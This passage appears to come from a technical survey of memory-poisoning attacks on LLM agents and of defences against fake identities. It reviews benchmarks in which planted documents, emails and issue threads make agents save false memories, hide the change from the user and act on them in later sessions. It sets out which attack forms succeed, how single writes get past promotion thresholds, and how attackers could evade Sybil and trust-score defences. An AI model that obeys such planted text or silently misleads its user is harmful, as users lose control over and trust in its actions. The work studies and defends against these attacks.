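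The researchers selected the 65 documents from a set of 70, keeping only those that two particular safety classifiers had missed and that had changed the agents' output, so 59 of 65 isn't an attack success rate. The 59 cases do show that the harm came about because the agents treated their actions as compliant with the rules.

In the detailed results, only two of the four classifiers, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, detected nothing, although the abstract reports this for all four. WildGuard flagged 14% of the documents on upload and 30% of the finished reports, and LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the finished reports. Still, none of the four flagged the documents or reports reliably. A document written as ordinary policy contains little malicious text for a classifier to detect, and whether the policy is genuine depends on who issued it.

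Labels helped if they lasted. An earlier defence, FIDES, marks untrusted content but keeps the mark only for the current session. It lost the mark in 101 of 110 tests that crossed into a new session, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Ahad and colleagues stored the mark with the document instead and removed certain instructions from marked documents when an agent retrieved them, which blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. They acknowledge that a summary can undo this. If an agent summarises a marked document, the system treats the summary as internal, so the content returns without its mark. (*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a memory firewall that carries provenance through such rewriting.)

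A memory entry can also name the wrong source even when the original text was correctly labeled. In *Is it my preference?* (2026), Bu, Shen and colleagues had agents read posts on a simulated social network, where software attached the publisher's identity to every post. The posts described another person's preference for a particular tool. In three memory systems, between 76% and 99% of the entries credited the preference to the agent's own user. Agents acted on the misattributed entries more than 90% of the time, but on correctly attributed ones about 8% to 9% of the time. An origin check that accepts any claim a note attributes to the owner would miss this error.

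### Bad lessons from good evidence

Consolidation can produce a bad rule even when nobody has planted anything. Kwon tested mem0 and LangMem on conversations in which Alice had been an administrator, assuming that she had since lost the role in a session the agent never saw. Both products kept the old remark as a plain fact, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction appeared in the same conversation, both products updated the memory and the model wrongly granted no requests.

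In *Useful Memories Become Faulty*, Zhang and colleagues examined lessons rather than facts, using puzzles about working out how one coloured grid turns into another. The puzzles are grouped into known families, and those in the same family share a method, so the researchers could check whether a lesson had captured the method or only the examples. The overfitting mentioned earlier came from giving the model puzzles from a single family. Its performance stayed stable on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations that needed the same method.

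Each near-duplicate raises the count but adds little evidence about where the lesson applies. Three almost identical successes can meet a threshold of three without showing that the lesson holds in any other situation. pskoett's requirement of two distinct tasks helps only if the tasks differ in the ways that matter to the rule.

The researchers also restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory, while it received the same puzzles in the same order:

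| Permitted updates | Later accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, without rewriting | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original attempts, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting did considerable damage, and so did writing new lessons with the old ones visible, because early mistakes could shape later entries. The gap between the last two rows suggests that some information is lost when a model first turns an attempt into a lesson. The number of updates also mattered. The 46% failure rate reported earlier came from updating the memory after each puzzle, but when GPT-5.4 consolidated all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds.

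Keeping the original records is useful because they are often more helpful than the lessons drawn from them, and because they let someone later check the evidence behind a rule. But they grow without limit, while curated memory has to stay small. A system could keep the records outside curated memory and store only a reference to them with each promoted rule.

### One source that looks like several

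A model seldom describes the same thing in the same words twice, so an agent that reads one page in three sessions may write three different notes. A system that recognises duplicates by their wording will then count them as three observations. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for rules that require more than one source.

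One simulation tested rules for deciding which claims could enter a memory shared by six agents. Three of the rules tried to discount copies before accepting a claim. One agent received a false claim from two sources, the second of which had copied the first. A separate model then answered a question using only the shared memory.

The model never repeated the false claim when the copy was word for word, because all three rules had kept it out, but it repeated the claim between 65% and 72% of the time when the copy was a paraphrase. The researchers then gave one of the rules the true record of who had copied whom, and the rate was zero for both kinds of copy. A version that compared meaning instead of wording let through only 10% of the false paraphrases.

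A record of who copied whom doesn't establish that a claim is true. With that record, the rule still admitted 95% of false claims that had a second, independent source, compared with 90% of true ones. Because the rules refused word-for-word copies, they also refused true claims that had no other support.

Some recent models recognise a shared origin on their own when they can see the pages. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models sets of differently worded pages that all depended on one weak source. Seven models treated the pages as corroboration in 29% to 96% of cases, while the other five, which included GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, did so in at most 5%. Those five also accepted 79% to 100% of claims that had independent primary records, so they weren't simply rejecting most claims.

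The worst-performing model still made the mistake in 22 of 30 cases when given a map of which page cited which. It made no mistakes when the pages came with another model's conclusion about their origin. This suggests judging whether the pages are independent when the agent reads them and saving the verdict with the note, because by the time of promotion the agent may have only its own paraphrases.

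### Several observations merged into one

Merging similar notes removes duplicates, but it can also remove the evidence that they were duplicates. When Li and colleagues used Mem0 as the shared store, it merged 67% of the accepted claims from one model's agents and 86% from another's into existing entries, but the store still held a false belief in about as many runs as before.

*Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods that filter out similar memories, because the number of entries left isn't the number of independent sources. Merging memories can also create a claim that no source made. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes models combining separately plausible facts into a conclusion the evidence doesn't support, and finds that such errors can be harder to reject when the evidence is spread across several places.

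Suppose an agent merges three notes into one entry with a count of three. That count is right if three developers reported the problem independently, but it should be close to one if all three notes came from the same page. An entry that contains only the text and the count looks the same in both cases.

The entry could instead keep a list of origins, and merging two entries would combine their lists. A page would count as one origin, however many times the agent read it or wrote notes about it. Software would have to record each origin when the agent reads the page, because the models in these experiments often dropped or changed the origin when they wrote the note.

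## Attacks that need only one memory write

An attacker needs to inflate a count only if a counter controls what enters the agent's memory. Many agents can also save a memory or edit a file directly, so an attacker who gets the agent to do this once can plant a claim where later sessions will find it. Several of the most effective attacks published in 2026 work this way.

### A false memory from one document

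Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested what they call sleeper memory poisoning. An attacker adds text to a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, that a user then gives to an assistant. The text is meant to make the assistant save a false statement about the user, which has no effect until a later conversation touches on the same subject.

The researchers paired documents with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 were about the user's preferences or beliefs, or the assistant's manner, and 200 were about actions the assistant should take with its tools. In one setup the model saved memories itself, and in the other a separate memory manager read the conversation and chose what to keep. The table shows how often the false memory was in the store afterwards.

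| Model | Preferences: model saves | Preferences: manager saves | Actions: model saves | Actions: manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

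Removing the models' memory tool lowered every rate, but a separate manager with no threshold still saved most of the false preferences for five of the six models.

These rates come from text refined by automated search. An older, simpler attack worked on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time when the model saved its own memories. GPT-5.5 also saved far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

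To measure the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues put false memories into the store and started new conversations. A model that selected relevant memories retrieved the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests, but for only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once a false memory about actions was in the input, the assistant did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of related tasks. When failures at earlier stages are included, the attack succeeded on 41% to 74% of related requests for memories about preferences and 3% to 66% for those about actions. The 3% almost certainly belongs to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely saved memories about actions.

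### Four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which an agent writes to long-term memory:

- **Explicit instruction.** Text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent complies.
- **Standing policy.** The agent's general instructions tell it to save whatever seems useful, and it judges that the text qualifies.
- **Compaction.** The software condenses the session when the input fills up or the session ends.
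- **Experience to procedure.** The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable skill.

Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases. They ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes, two open-source agents, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. They measured how often the planted instruction entered memory and, when it did, how often the agent followed it in a later session. Multiplying these two rates gives the success rate of the whole attack.

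| Type of attack | Channel | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: whole attack | Hermes: written | Hermes: whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Instruction | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | Instruction | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| Invented fact | Policy | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
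| Invented past success | Policy | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| Planted step in a skill | Experience | n/a | n/a | 58% | 36% |

Repetition was the best way to get a claim into Hermes's memory and the second best for OpenClaw, but the conditional command did better on both agents over the whole attack. MPBench can't isolate the effect of repetition, because the attacks also differ in wording and channel and there is no matched test in which the same claim appears only once. Still, an attacker facing either agent would have had a good alternative to repetition.

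Dash and colleagues attribute the gap between the agents to differences in their design. Hermes saved more readily and loaded its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw had to search for a memory before using it. In some tests, including those with email and web pages, the researchers put the planted text directly into the input and labeled it as external. An agent that has to fetch the text itself might behave differently.

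### One email

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested MemGhost, an attack delivered by real email. The attacker sends a single message to an inbox that also contains harmless ones, and can't observe the agent or try again. The researchers had already trained a language model to write the emails by trying them on a simulated agent.

An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a new session. The table gives the success rates for 56 test cases. Background runs were scheduled mailbox checks, and foreground runs followed a request from the user.

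| Model | Background | Foreground |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 71% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 79% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 48% |

The GPT-5.4 agent was OpenClaw. MiniMax's foreground rate was low mainly because it often revealed its working notes to the user. Caution played little part, since MiniMax saved the false memory in 98% of foreground runs.

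The choice of cases favoured the attack, because the researchers kept only the 108 of 200 false memories that changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when added to its memory by hand. An arbitrary false claim would probably have less effect.

A single write also isn't easy to get. Handwritten commands never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attacker without the skill or computing power to prepare one very effective message might therefore prefer to post several ordinary ones.

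In training, Zhang and colleagues gave five times as much reward for writing to an always-loaded file as for writing to storage that the agent has to search, so curated memory is the preferred target even for an attacker who ignores counts. But 86% of the background attacks still succeeded when the researchers disabled OpenClaw's memory files and gave it the searchable store Mem0 instead.

In another test, the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. The attack's success rate in foreground runs on OpenClaw fell from 75% to 2%, mostly because the agent disclosed the change. The agent still saved the false memory 68% of the time, so the user would have had to notice and remove it.

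In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) report similar results for an email attack on five agents. On average, about 98% of the planted memories entered the store and about 60% later took effect. Torres et al. criticise Zombie Agents, the web-page attack that filled a memory with copies of itself, for relying on repetition. They argue that it needs hundreds of stored copies, so simply removing duplicates would stop it.

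### Competition from existing memories

Some earlier attacks were tested on memories that held few other records. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, in which a hostile user sends a short series of queries that lead an agent to store misleading records. Other users of the same memory then get wrong answers. MINJA placed its records more than 95% of the time and produced the intended error more than 70% of the time on most datasets. MemoryGraft, another early attack, planted records of invented past successes for the agent to imitate.

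Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated MINJA under less favourable conditions in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026). Their agent answered questions about hospital patients, and the attack tried to make it return one patient's data in place of another's. They used 50 versions of the attack. In the first test the memory was empty, and in the second it held six genuine records, two of them about the patient in question.

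| Genuine records | Attack queries | Records retrieved | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine records about the patient were enough to stop nearly all the attacks. The agent retrieved the stored records whose text most resembled the new question, and genuine records matched more closely than planted ones, which also contained the second patient's number. Doubling the number of attack queries didn't help because the extra planted records still ranked too low to be retrieved. The attacks began succeeding again when the agent retrieved more records.

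Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard in a hospital system with millions of records. Their evidence comes from one pair of patients, one question and two small models from 2024. The agent's search also compared text letter by letter, while many current systems compare meaning.

Later tests found that harmless records gave weaker protection. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, put planted memories among up to 500 harmless ones. With all 500, the planted memories still corrupted the agent's behaviour in 39% to 44% of cases, or about 21% with a different search method. They deliberately left out harmless records that closely resembled the target case, whereas two of the six in the hospital study concerned the same patient. A few good records on the same subject may therefore protect the agent more than a large memory does.

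Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested how a single planted observation affected agents using five memory systems. They added it to the result of one tool call, then let the agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, continue with ordinary tasks. In the hardest version, the memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. The observation still changed at least one later task in 45% of runs with Memora, 31% with A-MEM, 22% with Mem0 and 13% with Graphiti, though it affected at most about 5% of individual tasks.

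Planted text had no effect on the fifth system, Letta, after the 50 earlier sessions. This is the most informative result for promotion, because Letta always keeps a core memory in the agent's input. Without those sessions, planted text affected about 15% of Letta's later tasks, and the rate was still steady more than 30 sessions later, while it declined in the other systems. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory.

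So existing records can keep a planted claim out of an always-loaded file or out of search results. They offer less protection once the claim is in the file, because it no longer competes with them for retrieval.

#### How one write becomes several

Yang and colleagues also traced the copies an agent makes when it acts on a planted memory and then records the task. In tests within one type of work, using text refined for each memory system, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one of these copies, even though the software left retrieved memories out of the records it used to write new ones.

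An attacker might therefore need to supply only the first of three observations, if the system counts the agent's own later notes as further evidence. MemoryDojo has no promotion threshold, so it doesn't show how often one observation would be enough. The result still strengthens the case for OpenClaw's rule that text recalled from memory can't count as something newly learned.

### Attempts in real use

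Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant recommendations in the memories of AI assistants. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed emailed links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. They found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields such as finance, health and law. The links were typically behind a button for summarising a page, and the prompt included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and free tools for making such buttons were available.

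The figures are for attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many memories actually changed. It says that the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier in its own Copilot. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, gives the number of companies as over 50, which is apparently the number of prompts.

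These companies did not need repetition, because one click was enough to deliver an explicit instruction. The prompt also arrived where the user normally types, so a check that rejects text from third parties could wrongly treat it as the user's own words.

Later attacks on coding agents were even more direct. The security company Tenable describes a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud and a variant, Miasma, which search a developer's computer for coding agents' settings files and add a command that the agent's software runs at the start of every session. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, says Miasma was first seen in June 2026. Whoever controls such a worm can already write to the store and can ignore any counter. Cisco also describes a compromise of Claude Code's memory files, but researchers carried it out as a demonstration.

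None of these reports describes an attacker manipulating a promotion count, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Microsoft was looking at links that open AI assistants, and it advises security teams to search those links for words like "remember". That search would miss three bug reports that repeat a false claim, because they contain neither the link nor the command. The attack wouldn't be visible in the agent's log either, so a victim might never discover the cause. Attackers have also had little time, since OpenClaw turned on nightly promotion by default only in version 2026.8.1. But attackers with an easier method have little reason to try a harder one, so there may actually have been few cases or none.

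### What a threshold can stop

Suppose again that a coding agent reads a project's public issue threads under pskoett's rule of three observations, but this time the attacker opens only one thread. If the agent follows the rule, it logs the claim with a count of one, and nothing reaches CLAUDE.md.

But pskoett's agent carries out promotions itself, so it must be able to edit CLAUDE.md. The threshold is an instruction to the model, and the software doesn't enforce it. If the thread persuades the agent to add the claim to the file at once, it can do so regardless of the count.

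A designer could close this route by letting the agent write only to the log and having separate software add rules to CLAUDE.md. That software would also have to keep the count, because an agent that can edit the log can enter a count of three when the true count is one.

The table compares the two designs. It keeps the earlier estimate's 29% chance of recording each planted claim and adds an invented 5% chance that a thread persuades the agent to edit CLAUDE.md directly. As before, each reading is independent, and the conditions on tasks and dates are met.

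| Planted threads read | Rule reaches CLAUDE.md if only the counter can add it | Rule reaches CLAUDE.md if the agent can also edit the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | 2% | 16% |
| 10 | 59% | 75% |

An attacker with three threads gets nearly all its chance of success from the direct route. Raising the threshold to five would reduce the 2% to zero but the 16% only to 14%.

OpenClaw's nightly job applies thresholds to what it promotes, but the agent can also edit MEMORY.md directly during a session. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked unmodified OpenClaw to read the unread email and update MEMORY.md. The agent saved three genuine details, along with a false claim about how to route outgoing mail that came from an attacker's message. In the next session, it added the attacker's preferred recipient to an email. The claim had appeared only once, and nothing required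 it to recur before the agent saved it.

A threshold therefore stops a single planted observation only if it applies to every route into curated memory, including direct edits, requests to remember something, end-of-session summaries and newly written skills. Even then, the claim from the single thread stays in the log with a count of one, and the agent can still read it there.

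## Defences against fake identities

Three observations from one person can meet a promotion threshold, even one that covers every route into curated memory. To count people instead of observations, a system needs identities that one person can't easily multiply, and Douceur's theorem rules out a complete solution unless some authority vouches for those identities. Practical defences limit how many fake identities an attacker can create, or how much influence those identities can gain. Most of these defences come from file-sharing and social networks, where every participant has an account, but much of what an agent reads isn't linked to an account or anything equivalent.

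### What could serve as an identity

| What the agent reads | Identity a counter could use | Who issues it | Cost of another one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Domain name | Registrar | Usually a small yearly fee; nothing on sites where anyone can post |
| Issue thread | Account on the code-hosting site | The site | Usually a free sign-up |
| Email | Address or sending domain | Mail provider or domain owner | Often nothing; a domain owner can create any number of addresses |
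| Its own notes from several sessions | Session number | The agent's software | Nothing, because the user's normal work starts new sessions |
| Memory shared by many agents | Each agent's access key | Whoever runs the memory | Almost nothing unless the operator limits registration |
| Memory shared within a company | Staff account | Employer | A second job or a stolen password |

A session number isn't really an identity, so no defence against fake identities can turn two sessions into independent sources.

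In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide deployments of AI agents by who governs them: one organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or no central authority. The same division is useful for memory. A company that runs a shared memory decides who gets an account, and a group of companies can agree on admission rules. One person's agent that reads the public web has to accept whatever identities other sites issue.

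### Raising the price of an identity

The simplest defence is to charge for each identity. Suppose, for illustration, that a planted rule is worth $1,000 to an attacker and one attempt in ten succeeds. Each attempt is then worth $100 on average, so a system that requires three identities would have to charge more than $33 for each one to make the attack unprofitable. If the attacker can reuse the same three accounts against 100 projects, the fee has to exceed $3,300. Few honest developers would pay even $33 to report a bug.

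Real prices can be far lower. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a set of public registries where AI agents have identities and anyone can rate them. It covers the registries' first months on three blockchains, up to 13 May 2026. An agent's owner can't rate it from the account that owns it, but can do so from a new account. The median cost of a rating was between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain. One top rating was enough to bring the median agent's average to 90 out of 100.

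Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as Sybil identities because their accounts had received their first money from a common source. A common source doesn't prove common ownership, since a platform may fund accounts for unrelated customers. But the largest groups also rated many agents one after another, leaving the same scores and tags. On two of the blockchains they studied, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings left 78% and 87% of the rated agents with no ratings.

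The researchers recommend capping the influence of each person or organisation behind the accounts, and making a score more expensive to change when more money depends on it. The second recommendation fits the earlier argument that a rule should require more evidence when a false one would be worth more.

A waiting period makes attackers spend time rather than money on fake accounts. If an agent ignored accounts less than a month old, an attacker couldn't open three accounts and use them the same day. But a patient attacker can open a hundred at once and wait for them all to age. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes Friedman and Resnick's analysis of communities where people can easily get new names. Such communities have to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient because many newcomers are honest. The alternative is to give each person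 a free name that they can't replace.

Proof of personhood tries to establish that each identity belongs to a different person. One version is the pseudonym party, a physical gathering where each person present gets one credential. If all the gatherings happen at the same time, nobody can attend two, which meets Douceur's condition that tests be simultaneous. These credentials could make a count of people accurate, but only among observations that carry them, and web pages and ordinary issue threads don't. A verified person can also pay two others to repeat a claim.

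### Using links between people

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) proposed using friendships to defend against fake identities. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and link them to one another, but a link to an honest person requires that person's consent. The network should therefore have an honest region and a fake region joined by only a few links, known as attack edges.

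SybilGuard checks a newcomer in three steps:

1. Each member pairs up their links at random and keeps the pairing. A route that arrives by one link always leaves by the link paired with it.
2. The member doing the checking and the newcomer each trace long routes through the network.
3. The member accepts the newcomer if enough of the routes cross.

In a well-connected honest region, the routes of two honest people will probably cross. A fake account's routes can enter that region only over an attack edge. Because the pairings are fixed, routes that cross the same attack edge follow the same path afterwards, so more fakes behind the edge don't add new paths. In a network with *n* honest members, SybilGuard accepts at most on the order of √*n* log *n* fakes per attack edge.

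*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) reduced this to the order of log *n* by using many short routes and comparing the links on which they end. In experiments with a million members, the method cut the number of accepted fakes by a factor of about 200. Yu and colleagues also explain that simpler checks do little because attackers can collect large numbers of internet addresses and pass CAPTCHAs on to other people to solve.

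#### Do real networks fit the assumptions?

Both methods assume that the honest region is fast mixing, meaning that someone who follows random links from any starting point soon becomes about equally likely to cross any link in the region. Nobody had confirmed this for real social networks when SybilGuard appeared, but Yu and colleagues later found supporting evidence in three large networks.

The assumption that attack edges are scarce has proved less reliable. An attacker can link each fake account directly to several honest people instead of building a large fake region. If each fake has three such links, a limit of ten fakes per link allows thirty fakes for every one that exists, so it excludes none of them. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Schoenebeck and colleagues showed that attacks of this kind defeat methods that look for two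 regions joined by few links. In *SoK* (2013), Alvisi, Clement and colleagues found the same weakness when they simulated such attacks on a real network.

These methods also work by finding the close-knit community around a trusted member, so they may exclude honest people who belong to a different community.

#### What this means for a threshold of three

SybilGuard and SybilLimit were meant for systems that can tolerate some fakes as long as most participants are honest, but three fakes are enough to meet a promotion threshold of three. SybilLimit's bound on accepted fakes per honest contact grows with the logarithm of the number of participants. With a million participants, ignoring constant factors, the bound would allow an attacker with one honest contact about 14 fakes, more than enough to supply all three observations.

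An agent reading web pages has no friendship network to examine, since anyone can create links between pages. A code-hosting site has more useful records, such as whose changes the maintainers have accepted, and getting a change accepted takes real work. But many people who report bugs have never contributed code, so a method that counted only reports from well-connected accounts would discard theirs along with the fake ones.

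### Trust that spreads from known members

EigenTrust, originally a reputation system for file sharing, scores members by letting trust flow outwards from a few who are trusted in advance. Each member divides their trust among the others according to past experience. In the version that Johnson uses, the scores in each round are

*t*(new) = (1 − ε) *C*ᵀ*t* + ε*p*.

Here *t* is the list of current scores, and *C* records the share of trust that each member gives each of the others. *p* lists the members trusted in advance, and ε is the share of all trust that returns to them each round. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing.

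In an example with an agent's owner, a developer and an attacker, only the owner is trusted in advance and ε is 0.2. The owner gives 80% of their trust to the developer and 20% to the attacker, who once made a useful contribution. The developer and the attacker each give all their trust to the owner. After one round, the developer's trust score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the attacker's is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

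| Stage | Owner | Developer | All the attacker's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After round 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| After round 2 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Final | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Final, if the attacker and one fake account trust only each other | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Final, if the attacker and 100 fake accounts trust only one another | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

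The first fake account more than triples the attacker's total and puts it above the developer's, because trust that reaches the two accounts circulates between them instead of returning to the owner. The other 99 add nothing. The example shows that Johnson's claim that nobody can gain trust by creating identities when some members are trusted in advance is too strong. Johnson's related point, that the group's total depends on the trust entering from outside, still holds. With Hopcroft and Sheldon's method, described earlier, this circulation wouldn't raise the attacker's own score.

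If the owner had given the attacker no trust, the total would be zero with any number of fakes. A personal agent could start from its owner's colleagues and a project's maintainers, and require a minimum combined trust behind a pattern. The three planted issue threads would then contribute nothing, but so would reports from three honest strangers, as with OpenClaw's origin check.

### Proposals for memory with many users or agents

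These defences fit shared memories better, because shared memories have accounts. Four recent proposals use them in some form: Johnson's Deliberative Curation, MolTrust (Kroehl, 2026, *Trust Without Trusting*), and the systems in *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) and *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026). The evidence for each is very different, and none has faced an attacker who could keep adding identities.

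| Proposal | Proofs | Tests | Identities available to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative Curation | Informal arguments | Simulation with 100 agents | Fixed share of the population |
| MolTrust | None for the identity rules | Small live service | No attack tested |
| PerMIT | Machine-checked for one user, on paper for a community | Simulated attacks, and 12 planted entries submitted to live agents | Two in the simulated attacks |
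| SuperLocalMemory | None | Scripted agents | Fixed number of agents |

#### Limits on each identity

Deliberative Curation has agents vote on what enters a shared knowledge base and gives each newcomer only the minimum voting weight. An attacker with *m* new identities gains at most about *m* times that minimum. If the minimum were 0.05 and the most trusted agent had a weight of 1, 20 fake identities would together have the same weight as that agent. Johnson acknowledges that an attacker can start thousands of agents at almost no cost, which could be enough to outvote the trusted ones. The paper suggests limiting how fast anyone can register identities and charging the people or companies that operate the agents.

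In Johnson's simulation, 83% of the entries that the full system accepted were good, compared with 79% under simple majority voting. With more hostile agents, the figures were 81% and 74%. The most useful component, hiding votes until everyone had voted, added 8 to 9 percentage points, and weighting votes by reputation added 3 to 7. Hiding votes makes honest votes more independent because agents can't copy one another, but it doesn't stop one attacker from casting several votes.

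#### Endorsements from different fields

MolTrust scores agents partly by who endorses them, and penalises most agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three fields. It covers eight fields, including commerce, travel and music. To avoid this penalty, an attacker usually has to build a presence in several unrelated fields. The system also attaches violations to the operator, so re-registering an agent doesn't clear its record.

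To detect groups of fake identities, MolTrust compares agents' sets of endorsers and puts agents in the same cluster if the overlap reaches 0.8. Overlap is usually measured as the number of endorsers two agents share divided by the number of distinct endorsers they have between them. By that measure, two agents with ten endorsers each would be in the same cluster if they shared nine, but not if they shared eight. An attacker who knows the threshold could arrange endorsements to stay below it.

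Kroehl describes these thresholds as working values that haven't been tested under attack, and the service had only dozens of agents. Requiring evidence from different fields would also work badly for many rules in agent memory, because a true statement about how one project builds its code has no evidence from travel or music, and may have none outside that project.

#### Approvals that add up

PerMIT protects a single user by controlling how outside text reaches the user's main agent, without relying on a count of sources. The main agent never receives the text of a web page or email directly, only a reference to it. A separate model without tools can read the text. Before the main agent can use the content, a person or a verifying model has to approve the exact wording.

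Jiang and colleagues proved two properties of this arrangement and checked the proofs with the Lean proof assistant. First, anything passed to a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something approved for that tool. Second, outside text can affect the agent's behaviour only through what the approval step displays. Three planted threads therefore have no more authority than one until someone approves their content. The proofs don't establish that the approvals are right.

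In tests with planted emails, no attack succeeded when a language model decided what to approve. But attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time even when the software approved everything, so the result is fairly weak evidence about the model's judgement. In the main tests, the models making these decisions also rejected 8% to 32% of harmless requests.

The community version counts approvals from different members. In the tested setup, an entry becomes available to everyone after ten identities from at least two separate pools, such as different organisations, endorse it. An identity can endorse the same text only once, even if the text is resubmitted. A single rejection freezes promotion, and the entry then needs 20 acceptances from a panel of up to 31 other members. One honest objection can therefore have a substantial effect, as one doubting comment did on the replica social network.

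Suppose that each honest reviewer catches a bad entry 60% of the time and that the attacker controls *f* of the ten endorsers. The probability that all the honest endorsers miss it is at most

0.4^(10 − *f*).

This is about 0.07% with two fake identities, 1% with five, 16% with eight and 100% with ten. The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on how much an identity costs. Jiang and colleagues limit their results to settings where an authority vouches for identities or each one has a real cost.

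A bad entry can also get through the panel, which raises the bound with two fakes to 0.9% per attempt. Requiring more endorsements doesn't reduce the risk from the panel. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts could have up to a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, although limits on submissions and penalties for rejected entries would slow the attacker down. Reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes increase the risk further, which is a reason to use different models.

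The researchers ran five billion simulated promotion attempts, and none of the nine attack strategies they tried exceeded the bound. The simulated reviewers caught bad entries at a fixed rate, however persuasive the text was. In a separate test, up to 90 live agents built a shared knowledge base about telephone support. None of 12 planted entries was promoted, but with so small a sample, the true success rate could be as high as 22%. The researchers leave open what an attacker could achieve by refining the text against live reviewers.

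The shared knowledge helped honest users. It raised later task scores by 14 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 for Kimi K2.5, with no clear gain for GLM-5. A memory that accepted input only from its owner would lose that benefit.

#### Trust scores for each agent

SuperLocalMemory stores memories on the user's computer for use by several agents. Each agent has a trust score that rises with consistent behaviour and falls when the agent writes contradictory or suspicious content. If the score is below 0.3, the software stops the agent from writing or deleting memories.

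In the sleeper test, an agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then began writing content that contradicted existing memories. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the limit. The agents followed a script, and the test measured their scores rather than the harm they did before being blocked.

That delay matters because an attacker needs only three writes to get a pattern promoted. Under Bhardwaj's update rule for the system, an agent starts with a score of 1, and each contradictory write subtracts at most 0.02, and less as the agent's history grows. After 100 good operations, an agent still at 1 would have to make about 84 contradictory writes in a row before the software blocked it. (The sleeper test used a different formula, so we can't tell from its figures how many writes were needed there.)

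An attacker who can register new agents can also get around the trust score. A new agent starts at 1 under the published rule and at 0.667 in the test, both well above the limit, so the attacker can plant each memory through a new agent that has never lost any trust.

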